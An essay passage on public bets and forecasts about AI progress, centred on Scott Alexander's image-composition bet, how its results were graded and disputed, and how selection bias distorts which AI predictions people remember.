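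The Nobel task is more open to argument. The Riemann proof is a historic achievement, but there is no Nobel prize in mathematics. The bet also requires "little or no human involvement", and VentureBeat reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The literary tasks may be even harder to settle, since the judges would have to decide whether a book that never won a Pulitzer was good enough to win one.

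### A bet that took three years to win

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a much narrower bet. He bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would get better at combining the objects in a request. Generators at the time could draw all the objects but often combined them wrongly. For example, when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

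On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available model five such prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. Readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his staff to grade the images, and they accepted only one. The llama's bell wasn't clearly on its tail, and the robot farmer didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim. The original terms specified a test in June 2025, so he couldn't have won that year anyway.

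| Date | Model | Alexander's score | Other verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | – | 2 of 5 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 (a forum post) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern agreed that Alexander had won |

The December verdict comes from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*. Even the colour of a ball was debatable. In Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, the graders complained that most of the "red" basketballs looked orange. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that in 2025 Gwern accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

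Forecasters had trouble predicting both the technology and how people would grade it. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people put the chance of a win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" in 2023 at 90%. The answer was no, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.81.

The final result was clear enough that Marcus, a critic, agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won, though he denied that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a prompt that failed, with a fox, a raven and a newspaper. If the bettors had agreed on a type of prompt and had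 Gwern write new examples on the day of judging, training on the old ones would not have helped.

### What an opponent adds

Cotra could decide by herself that a forecast was beaten in spirit. Alexander tried something similar but failed, because other people could hold him to a written promise. Having an opponent also makes it natural to name a judge, which solo forecasters seldom do. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage amended it and published the change.

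But two opponents only have to satisfy each other. Vitor and Alexander disagreed about whether AI can understand anything, and settled on a bet about five pictures. Marcus and Brundage kept the big question and left the difficult parts to their judges. A bet also needs someone willing to take it. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) made an offer that didn't lead to a bet, and Marcus says that Musk ignored two later offers of a million dollars. Ignoring an offer leaves the prediction as loosely worded as before, though it isn't evidence that the prediction is wrong. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted superhuman ability at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus calls this the same prediction with a later date, but the wording is different enough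 for Musk to deny it.

### The predictions people remember

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so its success rate will always be zero. AI Forecast Ledger includes predictions that came true, but it selects "the loudest public predictions", and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. One of its misses is Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, although Altman had written only that this "may" happen. The Archive similarly lists a 1965 prediction by the mathematician I. J. Good as a failure, although he said only that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. If he meant a 55% chance, he also thought there was a 45% chance that no one would.

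If 40 out of 100 predictions come true and people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will remember 30 failures and four successes. They will conclude that forecasters are right about 12% of the time. Forecasters who grade themselves can instead overestimate their accuracy, as the 94% Kurzweil gave himself suggests.

Collections of famous failures also favour predictions whose dates were too early. All of the Archive's entries from 1958 to 1988 are of this kind, and each had a deadline that visibly passed. The researchers who expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 2050 chose a date 25 years too late, but there will be no missed deadline to remind anyone of their error. It is easy to find only because the survey published its whole list of tasks before anyone knew the answers.
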